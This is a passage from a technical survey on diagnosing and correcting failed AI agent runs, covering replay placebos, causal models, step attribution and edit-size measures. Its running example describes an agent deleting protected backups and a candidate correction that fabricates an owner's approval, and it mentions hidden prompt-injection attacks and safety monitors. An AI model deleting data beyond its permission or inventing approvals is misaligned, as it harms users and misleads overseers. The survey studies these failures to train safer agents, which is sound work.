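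A correction that succeeds on replay may therefore owe its success to the second try. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, subtract this effect with a placebo. They restore a simulated back office of an online retailer to its state before step $t$, check that every earlier observation comes back byte for byte, substitute a new action $a'$ and let the same agent continue $k = 5$ times. Then they do the same with the agent's original action $a_t$. If $\bar{Y}(a)$ is the share of continuations that succeed after action $a$, the new action scores

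$$\bar{Y}(a') - \bar{Y}(a_t).$$

The study kept 62 failures that seemed robust because runs restarted just before the first irreversible action succeeded only 3.5% of the time on average. But replaying the original action as a placebo at a randomly chosen step led to success 27.7% of the time. The best of 13 models at proposing replacement actions had a raw success rate of 55.8%, or 51.3 points after subtracting its placebo rate. In one case, a replacement refund failed in all five continuations while the original action succeeded in three of five, so the correction did harm that the raw score alone would not have shown.

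The placebo is zero for C because every continuation of the original step 2 starts with the backups gone. Placebos matter more when the original action was not itself the harm, for example when the agent skipped a check it might well have made on a second try.

### Letting a model predict the rest

Some tools have no test version, and running them again to check an edit could mean resending an email to a customer. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, even *CausalFlow*, which otherwise re-executes everything after an edit, uses prediction when it has nothing to execute.

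Another language model usually makes the prediction. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), one prompt tells the simulating model to look for related results in a reference conversation, reuse any it finds, and otherwise generate reasonable ones. If the reference were the failed disk-space run, a model following this prompt would return the stale reading again.

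*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) defends loose simulation. It argues that, for an agent learning to use a weather tool, the actual weather in Seattle matters less than picking the right tool, passing the right city and date, and reading the answer correctly. It also cites a search agent that did about as well when trained on results from a seven-billion-parameter simulator as when trained with real search.

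That argument is fair for learning to call tools, but it doesn't carry over to judging corrections, where the developer needs to know what this deletion would have done to this disk. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can reliably stand in for real tools, points out that earlier work on such simulators had no formal measure of how closely they match the real tools. A developer can still use a simulator that nobody has compared with the real tool to find corrections worth replaying, but should not rely on it to judge which ones are safe.

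### Keeping the luck of the original run

In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) ask whether a different treatment would have saved a patient who died. A hospital cannot replay the patient's case to find out. A good answer should use the information in the patient's record about hidden circumstances, because simulating new patients with the same symptoms only shows what usually happens.

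A *structural causal model* makes that possible by separating the rules of a system from its luck. It writes each variable as

$$X_i = f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i),$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ are the variable's direct causes and $U_i$ is noise standing for everything the model leaves out. In an agent's environment, the observation $o_t$ would be a function of the state, the action and the noise. Once the noise has a value, everything else follows.

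The standard names for the three steps of the salary example in the first section are *abduction* (inferring the noise from what happened), *action* (imposing the new action) and *prediction* (recomputing everything that follows).

When the outcome is one of several categories, the model needs a function that gives each category its correct probability. The *Gumbel-max* construction draws a random number $u_j$ between 0 and 1 for each possible outcome $j$, converts it to a score $g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$, and selects

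$$Y = \arg\max_j \,\{\log p_j + g_j\}.$$

This selects outcome $j$ with probability exactly $p_j$. To compute a counterfactual, one draws scores that would have produced the observed outcome, replaces each $p_j$ with its probability $p'_j$ under the new action, and takes the maximum again.

Suppose a cleanup command finishes with probability 0.6 and times out with probability 0.4, and a corrected command finishes with probability 0.7. (*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same figures for a choice between two words.) Fresh replays of the corrected command would finish 70% of the time, whatever happened in the recorded run. Under the Gumbel-max method, the probability depends on that run. If the original command finished, the corrected one is certain to finish, because the correction makes finishing more likely and timing out less likely. If the original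 timed out, the corrected one finishes 25% of the time. Weighted by how often the original finishes or times out, these probabilities average to the same 70%, since $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.7$.

The certainty in the first case comes from a property called *counterfactual stability*. If outcome $i$ occurred, a different outcome $j$ can take its place only if the new action raises the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than that of $i$:

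$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}.$$

In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) apply the method to whole sequences. They infer the noise at each recorded step and search for the best sequence with a limited number of changed actions. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) applies the method to a language-model agent. The agent's own noise is already known because the software sampled it, so only the environment's noise has to be inferred from the record.

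### Why data cannot settle the question

Stability is an assumption, and experiments can't test it. Oberst and Sontag show why with a case of four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability under the original action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the new action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose outcome 2 occurred. One possible mechanism draws a number between 0 and 1 and lays the outcomes side by side, each in an interval as wide as its probability. If the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, outcome 2 means that the number fell between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the new action, that range belongs to outcome 3, or to outcome 4 if outcome 4 comes before outcome 3 in the order. The Gumbel-max mechanism instead gives outcome 2 again with a probability of about 77%, and otherwise outcome 4. It rules out outcome 3 because outcome 3 became less likely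 while outcome 2 did not.

All three mechanisms produce the same frequencies under both actions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Each run shows the result of only one action, under its own noise.

In software, developers can partly avoid this problem. If the randomness comes from a seeded generator, they can save its position, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp did, and run the other action from there. But an edit can shift the later draws. Correction D includes an extra tool call, and if that call uses a random number, every later call gets a different one.

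When nobody can control the noise, a developer can look for a correction that doesn't depend on the mechanism. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) computes bounds on the counterfactual probabilities and looks for changes that achieve a desired expected return for any probabilities within those bounds. In the four-outcome case, a cautious developer would likewise accept the new action only if outcomes 2, 3 and 4 were all tolerable.

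The model of the environment can also be wrong. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, hid their glucose levels and diabetes status from the model, and learned a treatment policy from the remaining data. Standard evaluation methods and the counterfactual estimate both rated this policy above the one that had produced the data, but it was actually worse. According to the model, a tenth of the patients had died but would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. Likewise, a model of the disk-space task that leaves out approvals would predict a good outcome for correction B.

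Fresh replays are usually more useful for choosing training targets, because the retrained model will face new runs with new randomness. The previous section's requirement that a correction succeed with probability at least $\bar\gamma$ already averages over that randomness. Keeping the original randomness is more useful for deciding whether the agent's action caused this particular failure.

### The bear and the lion

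Language models also produce text by random draws, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the same construction applies to them. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers the noise behind an existing sentence and reuses it to find what the model would have written after an intervention. This seems to be what C needs, since we could change step 2, keep the agent's noise, and see what the same agent does at step 3.

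*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) explains how token-level inference can mislead. In its example, an agent playing a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene a lion approaches, and option 2 is to face it. Token-level inference raises the probability of whichever token the agent produced before, so the agent's cautious choice with the bear leads to a prediction that it will act recklessly with the lion. When agents write free text instead of picking numbers, the inference follows the wording and can miss the action's purpose.

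Their remedy is a variable $Y$ for the meaning of an action, such as cautious or courageous. The method infers the noise behind the observed meaning instead of the observed tokens and works out the meaning $Y'$ that the agent's action would have had in the new situation $s'$. It then chooses an action $a'$ to fit:

$$P(a' \mid s') = \mathbb{E}_{Y'}\left[\frac{P(Y' \mid s', a')\, P_A(a' \mid s')}{P(Y' \mid s')}\right].$$

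The term $P_A(a' \mid s')$ is the model's ordinary probability of taking that action, and the rest of the fraction gives more weight to actions with the right meaning. Developers need only samples from the model, not access to its internals.

In one experiment, Pona and colleagues altered the internals of the language model GPT-2 XL to shift the biographies it writes from men to women, and checked whether the person's profession stayed the same. Across 250 biographies, the most probable profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and 40% with the token-level method. When another language model had to find the categories itself, the figures were 12% and 38%. In a second experiment, they replaced one token in the prompt for a Reddit comment. With GPT-2 XL, the comment's emotion changed in 2% of cases with their method and 32% with the token-level method. With a small Llama model, the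 figures were 5% and 37%.

These results show that the method preserves the meaning it is designed to preserve, but they can't show that the counterfactuals are true, since nobody can observe what would have happened. The experiments also used short texts, not long runs with tools.

An agent's predicted behavior after the edit depends heavily on the choice of $Y$. If $Y$ records that the disk-space agent acts without reading the rules, the counterfactual agent will probably be careless again. But the record also fits a $Y$ in which the agent checks its results, and in that case the counterfactual agent will measure the free space after C, as it did in the original run.

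### When the environment varies a little

A correction can succeed in every replay of one environment and still depend on a detail of it. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds*, study the corresponding problem for people, who rarely carry out advice exactly. Someone who sets out to earn 1,000 dollars more may end up with 990. Earlier methods added noise once, to the finished result. Xuan and colleagues add it after every action, so that longer plans face more of it. They measure the damage with the *invalidation rate*,

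$$\mathrm{IR}(\check{x}) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[f(\check{x}) - f(\check{x} + \epsilon)\big].$$

Here $f$ is 1 for a favourable decision and 0 otherwise, $\check{x}$ is the situation the advice aims for, and $\epsilon$ is the noise. If the advice works when followed exactly, the rate is the share of noisy attempts that fail.

Their method handles tables of personal data, but the measure also applies to trajectories. A developer can replay a correction in slightly altered environments and count how often $z$, which is 1 when a run does the task and breaks no rule, drops to 0. C frees 15 GB more than the user needs, but if cache sizes in similar cases were spread evenly from 30 to 80 GB, C would free too little in a fifth of those cases.

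D would fall short just as often, but it would do better than C if the retention rules also protected caches. An agent following C would delete the cache anyway, while one following D would have read the rule first and could stop, provided the replay lets it act freely from that point.

The variations should also be realistic. Xuan and colleagues draw noise that favours combinations of values found in the data. In the disk example, a test that shrinks /build-cache should also lower the total used space shown at step 1, or the agent will face a disk that could not exist.

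Accumulating noise is a serious problem in long runs. If each step had an independent 2% chance of going off course, a four-step plan would stay on course 92% of the time. A 66-step plan, the average length of the failures in *ReplayRCA*, would do so 26% of the time. These figures apply to a fixed script. An agent that continues live can notice a timeout and try again, which is another reason to judge a correction by replay rather than by its recorded text.

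### Three kinds of plausibility

In their survey, Karimi and colleagues give three definitions of plausibility: permitted values, likely cases, and closeness to real or typical examples. Each can be used to test an edited trajectory, but they catch different faults.

A program can check that an edit uses permitted values, for example that the tool exists, the arguments parse and the path is legal. This removes many broken edits, but C passes despite its stale reading, because any figure up to the size of the disk is a legal amount of free space. The fault appears only when someone compares the reading with the action before it. E also passes because the log archive exists, even though the agent had not seen it.

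A developer can test closeness by finding the most similar unedited run. C and D would probably match ordinary cache cleanups. B would match runs in which an owner had approved a deletion. Those runs would contain a message from the owner, which B lacks, but one missing message may hardly change a similarity score computed over thousands of words. A close match is a reason to compare the two runs by hand.

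Likelihood depends on whose behaviour sets the standard. Fluent text is likely in general, but what matters for training is whether the model would ever reach the edited history. Writing $\pi_\theta$ for the model's policy, as before, the probability that it arrives at state $s_t$ is

$$P_\theta(s_t) = P(s_1)\prod_{i=1}^{t-1} \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)\, P(o_i \mid s_i, a_i).$$

In a correction pair for step 2, the model produced the history, so the training example starts from a situation the model does reach. Later steps follow an action it did not take. If a stronger model writes the next twenty steps in its own style, the trained model becomes less likely to produce the same sequence with each step, and the last steps train it for situations it will rarely see.

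Researchers call this mismatch between training and use *covariate shift*. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured it on ten programming problems. They made 50 runs each of an expert model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two smaller student models that had been trained on the expert's runs. At every turn they converted the history so far into a vector and measured how far the students' vectors lay from the expert's. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing. Different samples of the expert's runs stayed close to each other throughout.

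### Corrections that start from the model's own mistakes

The classic remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) and tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. The learner acts, and an expert reviews each state the learner reached. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it, the expert supplies a better action whenever it disagrees with the learner's. The learner then trains on all the examples collected so far, and the cycle repeats. Each example combines a state the learner reached with the expert's choice of action, much as a correction pair does.

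The original procedure is awkward for language-model agents. Lauffer explains in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that the expert supplies only one action per state and never finishes the run, so there is no completed expert run to check with unit tests. Querying the expert at every step is also expensive.

In the version Lauffer and colleagues developed at Scale AI, the expert finishes the task. The student starts a bug-fixing task, and at a random turn between 0 and 30 the expert takes over. The expert sees the student's history but is not told that another model wrote the earlier steps. The researchers keep only the runs that pass all unit tests and don't get stuck repeating themselves. They train the student on the expert's steps alone. The student's steps remain in the history but are *masked*, meaning that training does not make them more probable.

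The table gives results for a student with 32 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

| Additional training data | Bugs fixed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| Corrections without masking the student's steps | 31.8% |
| Corrections without the repetition filter | 36.4% |

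Training on fewer than 2,000 runs, half of them corrections, worked better than training on 3,000 full expert runs. Masking accounted for nearly all of the gain, but it made no difference for a smaller student with seven billion parameters. For that student, removing the repetition filter cut the success rate on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of bugs, from 17% to 11%. The filter had removed only 3.6% of the larger student's runs and 8.5% of the smaller one's, and the removed runs had all passed their unit tests.

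Switching from student to expert later seemed to help a little, but the differences were too small to be strong evidence. Training sets with switches at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 gave 31%, 32.4% and 32.6%. The method lacks DAgger's theoretical guarantee. The corrections also become outdated, because a student that has learned from them no longer takes the same first actions. Lauffer and colleagues suggest collecting new corrections in several rounds.

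Bug fixing is also an easier test, because an expert who takes over after a bad edit can usually undo it. In the disk-space run, an expert who takes over before step 2 can still produce something like D. By step 3 the backups are gone, and the best the expert can do is stop and tell the user. A filter that keeps only safe and successful runs would discard that continuation, even though the continuation shows how an agent should behave after causing harm.

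## Finding the step that has to change

A failed run rarely shows which step a developer should correct. In the disk-space example, most people would choose step 2, where the agent deletes /backup. Step 1 is also a candidate, because the agent would probably have left the backups alone if it had opened RETENTION.txt then. A developer could also correct the reasoning that made deleting /backup look sensible.

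Researchers use three rules to choose which step to change. The *severity rule* picks the earliest step whose action exceeds a set danger threshold. The *outcome rule* picks a step whose replacement makes the failed run succeed. The *thought rule* picks the reasoning behind the dangerous action and lets the agent act again from a corrected version of it.

### Severity and outcome

If $g(s_t, a_t)$ estimates how dangerous an action is in its context and $\kappa$ is the threshold, the severity rule picks

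$$t^{*} = \min\{t : g(s_t, a_t) \geq \kappa\}.$$

In the disk-space run, that is step 2 for any sensible threshold. Several training methods choose their steps in roughly this way. *COMPASS* (2026) corrects search agents at the first risky step, and *SafeBranch* (2026) rolls the unsafe runs of embodied agents back to the safety-critical step and requests a repaired output there. *StepGuard* (2026) instead plans a first unsafe action, builds a run around it, and then branches into safe alternatives from the history just before that action.

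The rule can be applied without a rerun, but the danger may build up over several steps. *StepSafe* (2026), which trains a monitor to stop agents in time, therefore labels a window with an early signal, a boundary and the last step at which someone could still prevent the harm. In the disk-space run, the early signal might be the listing at step 1, which shows a retention file next to a backup directory. The boundary and the last chance to prevent the harm both fall at step 2, before the deletion runs, but in a longer run they could be far apart.

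For the outcome rule, the usual definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They call a mistake a *decisive error* if correcting it, and letting the later actions adjust, would have made the run succeed. If a run contains several, the earliest counts:

$$t^{*} = \min\{t : y(\tau) = 0 \ \text{and}\ y(\tau^{(t)}) = 1\}.$$

Here $\tau^{(t)}$ is the run with step $t$ corrected, and $y$ is 1 for success, as before.

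A program that applied this formula to every step of the disk-space run could well pick step 1, because an agent that had read the retention rules there would probably have kept the backups. But step 1 lists the disk, which is a good way to start. Zhang and colleagues avoid this result by considering only steps that are mistakes. Somebody then has to judge which steps are mistakes, because a rerun can't determine that.

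### How CausalFlow scores a step

*CausalFlow* applies the outcome rule by trying almost every step. The agent's software first logs the run as a sequence of typed entries, such as reasoning, tool calls and tool responses. For each entry except the last, a language model receives the problem, the earlier entries and a description of the failure, and writes $K = 3$ lightly edited replacements. The program inserts a replacement, recomputes everything after it and checks the result. The entry's *causal responsibility score* is

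$$\mathrm{CRS}(s_i) = \max_{k \in \{1,\ldots,K\}} \mathbb{I}\big[\, y(\tau[i \leftarrow s_i'^{(k)}]) = 1 \,\big],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A single success out of three is enough for a score of 1. If several replacements succeed, the program keeps the one closest to the original wording.

MBPP, a set of short Python problems, is the only dataset where recomputing means running code. On the others, a language model predicts or grades the outcome, although one passage in the paper describes execution for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

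The table compares *CausalFlow* with two methods that revise a whole answer. In Self-Refine, a model criticises its own answer and rewrites it. In Self-Reflection, a model learns that its answer was wrong, writes a diagnosis and answers again.

| Benchmark | CausalFlow: failures repaired | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 173 of 330 (52.4%) | 2.9% | 21.3% |
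| MBPP (Python programs) | 201 of 488 (41.2%) | 80.3% | 56.4% |
| SealQA Hard (web search) | 32 of 146 (21.9%) | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| MedBrowseComp (medical browsing) | 149 of 335 (44.5%) | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| All four | 555 of 1,299 (42.7%) | | |

On MBPP, Self-Refine repaired almost twice the share of failures that *CausalFlow* did. The programs are short and the tests have a clear pass or fail result, so rewriting the whole function is an easy way to pass. But a rewrite makes a poorer correction pair because it changes many things at once and doesn't show which decision was wrong.

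The GSM8K comparison makes *CausalFlow* look better than it should. Having to produce typed entries lowered its agent's accuracy to 75.0%, against 88.1% for the same model answering freely. The agent therefore started with 330 failures instead of 157, and all the repairs together raised it to 88.1%, the plain model's accuracy without repairs. Some of the repaired failures may have come from the logging format. The repair prompts also contained the correct answer, while the published prompts for the other two methods do not.

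The total of 1,299 failures is also a little uncertain, because the MBPP row lists 947 problems but 523 passes and 488 failures, which add up to 1,011.

The paper defines the precision of its scores as the share of entries scoring 1 for which some replacement reverses the outcome. By the definition of the score, this should be 100%, but the paper reports values from 68% to 84%. One possible explanation is that the check used new replacements or new runs, in which case 16% to 32% of those entries failed to repeat their success.

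None of the four benchmarks concerns safety, and the paper leaves training a model on its pairs to future work. The lack of safety tasks matters for the outcome rule, because an agent solving a mathematics problem can correct an error at any point before it answers. In the disk-space run, however, the backups are already gone by step 3, so no replacement for step 3 or 4 can succeed.

### Would a second try have worked anyway?

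The placebo test from the previous section would show how many of these repairs came from retrying alone. *CausalFlow* instead repeated its whole procedure three times on 12 failed mathematics runs and repaired seven, eight and six of them. These repeats show how consistent the method is, but not how many of the runs would have succeeded without an edit. Canale and Soulis write that neither *CausalFlow* nor the similar methods they review report a placebo control.

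The scoring formula makes the omission more serious because it takes the best of three tries, and the chance of a lucky success grows with each try, just as the chance of a judge's error does. According to Canale and Soulis, unguided reruns repaired 6.9% of the failures in Luan and colleagues' dataset. At that rate, if the tries are independent, three useless edits will give a step a score of 1 about 19% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten steps gets that score is 88%. "Any success out of three" is therefore a weak test for a live agent, although the rate will differ for other agents and the problem disappears when everything after the edit is fixed code.

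Reruns can vary much more than this. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) ran a robot-control model three times from each of many identical starting points, and the three outcomes differed for 39% to 60% of the starting points, depending on the task. The simulator was deterministic, so all of the disagreement came from the model's random choice of actions. When the researchers also fixed that randomness, three repeats agreed for all 100 starting points tested. They also counted how often an intervention made a run fail that would have succeeded, which cannot be measured from failed runs alone.

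Controls are becoming more common. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the REFLECT method tried placebo edits and edits at the wrong step, and *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes another method, AED, which retries the original action where the system allows it. Editing the wrong step is an especially useful control here because it tests the choice of step separately from the benefit of a hint.

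### Stabbed and poisoned

Even with perfect controls, the outcome rule can miss the step that caused the damage. It relies on the counterfactual test of causation, which counts a step as a cause only if the failure would not have happened without it. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) attributes this difficulty to factors that are neither necessary nor sufficient by themselves. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) developed a theory of *actual causation*, or what caused a particular event, that can handle such cases. *CausalFlow* cites this theory as an inspiration, but its score uses only the counterfactual test.

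*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the standard example of *preemption*, in which Jim is stabbed and poisoned, and dies. If the stabbing killed him before the poison could work, then the stabbing caused his death, even though the poison would have killed him anyway.

An agent can behave the same way. Suppose that in every replacement for step 2 of the disk-space run, the agent looks at some other directory, then deletes /backup at step 3. Step 2 then scores 0, although it destroyed the backups in the recorded run.

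Halpern's later version of the definition handles this by holding some of the other events at their actual values. An event $X = x$ is a cause of the failure $\varphi$ if both happened, and if some alternative $x'$ and some set of other events $W$, with actual values $w^{*}$, satisfy

$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w^{*}]\; \neg\varphi.$$

In words, changing $X$ while keeping $W$ as it was would have prevented the failure. A last condition requires that changing only part of $X$ would not have prevented it. In the recorded run, step 3 only checked the free space. If we keep step 3 the same and change step 2, the backups survive, so step 2 is a cause.

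A developer can make this check by keeping the later actions from the log instead of letting the agent continue. The live replay also shows that the agent would delete the backups when starting from a second state. A pair for step 2 is still sound, but the developer probably needs another one for step 3.

*Overdetermination* can also prevent a single edit from working. Suppose the agent deletes /backup at step 2 and posts a password in a public channel at step 3, and the verifier fails a run for either. If only step 2 is corrected, the run still fails if the agent posts the password again, and correcting only step 3 leaves the backups deleted. Both steps then score 0, so a search for one decisive step finds none. Under Halpern's later definition, the two steps together are the cause.

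The practical remedy is to consider each harm separately. If $\varphi$ is "the backups are gone" instead of "the run was unsafe", correcting step 2 is enough. The severity rule also works well, because it flags step 2 and then, once that is corrected, step 3. For five of the 62 failures in Canale and Soulis's benchmark, none of the 13 models found a single-action fix. Some of these failures may have had two causes, though they may simply have been hard to fix.

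The opposite error occurs when a late rescue gives a score of 1 to a step where nothing new went wrong. For example, an agent might misread a table at step 3 and carry the wrong figure to step 8, where a replacement thought states the right one, so step 8 gets a score of 1. Canale and Soulis note that their own measure also credits an effective intervention whether or not it falls on the earliest cause. A pair from step 8 can teach a model to notice an error, whereas a pair from step 3 can teach it to avoid the error. When the harm is irreversible, only the earlier correction would have prevented it.

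### Guessing from the log

Testing every step takes a lot of work, so many developers would like to use a model to identify the faulty step from the log. Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark to measure how well this works. It contains 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

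The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. Guessing a step at random would be right 19% of the time on the shorter logs from automatically generated systems and 4% of the time on the longer logs from the hand-built system. GPT-4o did worse than chance on the shorter logs when given the whole log at once. Every method's accuracy fell to nearly zero on logs of 93 to 130 steps.

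*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that some errors came from miscounting, since models sometimes named a step number higher than the number of steps in the log. Numbering the steps in the prompt and adding the annotators' guidelines raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the hand-built system from 6% to 24%. GPT-5 also scored 24% on that system, and 46% on the generated systems.

Scores from October 2026 are no better when models judge one step at a time. *DeFA* (2026) reports 22% to 27% for three models using that method, and about 60% if an answer within three steps of the right one counts as correct. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna scored 32% and 19% on the two parts of the benchmark. Both papers use these scores as baselines for their own methods.

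Low agreement with the labels is partly due to problems with the labels themselves. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the cases and considered 14 uncertain. In nine of the uncertain cases, the agents had made several separate attempts, each with its own possible error, and in seven, the reviewers found no clear mistake at the marked step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. The annotators also worked from the logs without rerunning anything, so even the clear labels are judgements about what a correction would have done.

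High agreement can also mislead. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. The accuracy of that shortcut falls to near chance on failures whose decisive step can be confirmed by replay. When they forced a strong model to intervene at the last step, its score dropped by 17.1 points.

### Testing the guess

DoVer, short for "do-then-verify", treats a model's reading of the log as a hypothesis to test. It divides a run into attempts, starting a new one wherever the agents made a new plan. For each attempt, a model names a suspect step and gives a reason. Another prompt turns this diagnosis into an edit, either to the overall plan or to an instruction that the coordinating agent sent to another agent. DoVer then restores the saved state just before that point, applies the edit and lets the system continue. It repeats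 this process for a total of three runs.

A hypothesis is *validated* if at least two of the three runs succeed. It is *refuted* if the agents carry out the edit in at least two runs but make little or no further progress, and *partially validated* if they make clear progress without succeeding. Any other result is *inconclusive*.

Ma and colleagues tested 234 such edits on three sets of questions that mostly require web browsing. They validated 49 hypotheses, partially validated 16, refuted 46 and could not decide on 123. Of the hypotheses they fully validated or refuted, nearly half were wrong. In one refuted case, the model attributed the failure to an agent not finding a file, but the agent had already opened that file, so telling it to open the file again changed nothing.

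Many inconclusive results came from instructions the agents couldn't follow. In one case, the edit told a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen. After the researchers added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three of the previously inconclusive cases. A failed edit is therefore poor evidence against a hypothesis unless someone checks that the agent carried it out.

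The edited runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on the two harder sets, 27.5% on the easier one, and 49% on mathematics problems with a different agent system. Two methods that gave feedback only at the end of the run repaired none of 26 failures on one of the harder sets, which suggests that intervening near the error helps. The main comparisons don't include an unedited rerun, but the two-out-of-three requirement gives some protection against lucky successes. If each run had a 6.9% chance of succeeding by luck, a useless edit would meet the requirement 1.4% of the time, compared with 19% under *CausalFlow*'s rule.

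### Correcting the thought and letting the agent act

A dangerous action often follows from a thought that contains the mistake in plain words. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, correct the thought before the agent acts. Their Thought-Aligner is a small language model, with either 1.5 or seven billion parameters, that sits between an agent's reasoning and its tools. It receives the user's instruction $I$, the earlier thoughts and observations $h_{i-1}$ and the new thought $T_i$, and returns

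$$T_i^{\text{safe}} = \pi_\phi(I, h_{i-1}, T_i).$$

The agent then chooses its action again, starting from the corrected thought. Nobody retrains the agent itself.

To make the training data, four large models wrote more than 20,000 instructions covering ten kinds of risk and simulated agents carrying them out. Human annotators found the earliest unsafe thought in each run and wrote a minimally edited safe version. The May 2026 version of the paper uses over 74,000 pairs. In about 33,000, the original thought was already safe and the target is identical to it, which teaches the model to leave good reasoning alone. The other 41,000 or so pair an unsafe thought with its correction. Training on the already-safe pairs first worked better than mixing the two sets.

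Thought-Aligner raised average safety from about 50% to about 90% across two benchmarks and six agents. The larger version raised the average from 55% to 95% on ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools, and from 38% to 87% for behaviour on Agent-SafetyBench. Large general models did less well in the same role. For an agent based on Llama 3.3, the best of four such models reached 73% on ToolEmu, compared with 93% for Thought-Aligner.

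A model judge produced the ToolEmu scores, and it may give some credit for thoughts that merely sound safer. In the disk-space example, both B and a good correction could begin with an edited thought at step 2. B keeps the deletion and adds a false approval. A good correction might add that the retention file could restrict what the agent may delete, and the agent would then probably open the file and produce something like D. Jiang and colleagues regenerate the action, so a better thought could change what the agent does, but the new action has to be checked to see whether it did.

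There is some reason to edit the thought rather than add a warning after it. *The Self-Correction Illusion*, by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, describes an experiment on mathematics and logic problems that moved identical false claims between a model's own reasoning and messages from users or tools. The rate at which models explicitly corrected a claim changed by 23 to 93 percentage points depending on its source. The paper's title suggests that models overlook errors in their own reasoning, so an agent may well carry a bad thought through many later steps.

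The thought rule still needs someone to decide which thought is unsafe, and the annotators' instruction to find the earliest one is the severity rule applied to reasoning. A cautious reader will object to many harmless thoughts. This did little damage on ToolEmu, where helpfulness rose for five of the six agents when they used the larger corrector, although the paper gives two figures for the Llama agent, 39.6% and 59.7%, in different tables. It did much more damage on AgentDojo, where users make legitimate requests and attackers hide instructions in the data. The share of user tasks completed there fell from 65% to 34% for one agent and from 78% to 32% for another.

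## Measuring how small an edit is

Once a developer has found the step to change, several replacements may work. Most methods keep the smallest, but they don't all measure size the same way. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) applies counterfactuals to sequences of actions. If a plan ends with a bank denying someone a loan, for example, the goal is to find a plan that ends with approval and is "close" to the original. Somebody still has to define "close", which for an agent's run could mean that few words changed, few actions changed, or the world ended up nearly the same. These measures can rank the same corrections in opposite orders.

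### Two words out of three

*CausalFlow* compares the original step and its replacement word by word. Let $x$ be the list of tokens in the original and $y$ the list in the replacement. If $L$ is the length of the longer list and $m$ is the number of positions at which both lists have the same token, the score is

$$\mathrm{Minimality}(x, y) = \frac{m}{L}\left(1 - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{|x| - |y|}{L}\right).$$

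A higher score means a smaller edit, and the program keeps the successful replacement that scores highest.

Suppose the command at step 2 of the disk-space run was "rm -r /backup", where "rm" deletes and "-r" includes everything inside a directory. Splitting it at the spaces gives three tokens. Changing the command to "rm -r /build-cache" leaves two of the three in place, for a score of 0.67. Changing it to "rm -r /" also scores 0.67, although that command asks the machine to delete everything on it. (Many systems block it by default.)

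Suppose the replacement is "cat RETENTION.txt && rm -r /build-cache", which reads the retention file first. Its first three tokens are "cat", "RETENTION.txt" and "&&", and none matches the token at the same position in the original. The score is therefore 0, the same as for a completely unrelated command.

The score also depends on how much text surrounds the change. If the step includes an unchanged 40-word thought, changing the directory leaves 42 of 43 tokens in place and scores 0.98, even if the new directory is "/".

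The paper describes the part in brackets as a length penalty, but the printed formula penalises only replacements shorter than the original. If an editor appends ten tokens to a ten-token thought, half the positions match, the difference $|x| - |y|$ is negative, and the bracket becomes 1.25, which raises the score from 0.5 to 0.625. The reverse edit, cutting 20 tokens to ten, scores 0.375. The formula was probably meant to use the absolute difference, which would give both edits a score of 0.375. If the software follows the printed version, it favours replacements that add text, such as correction B, which inserts a false claim of approval.

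### When the measures disagree

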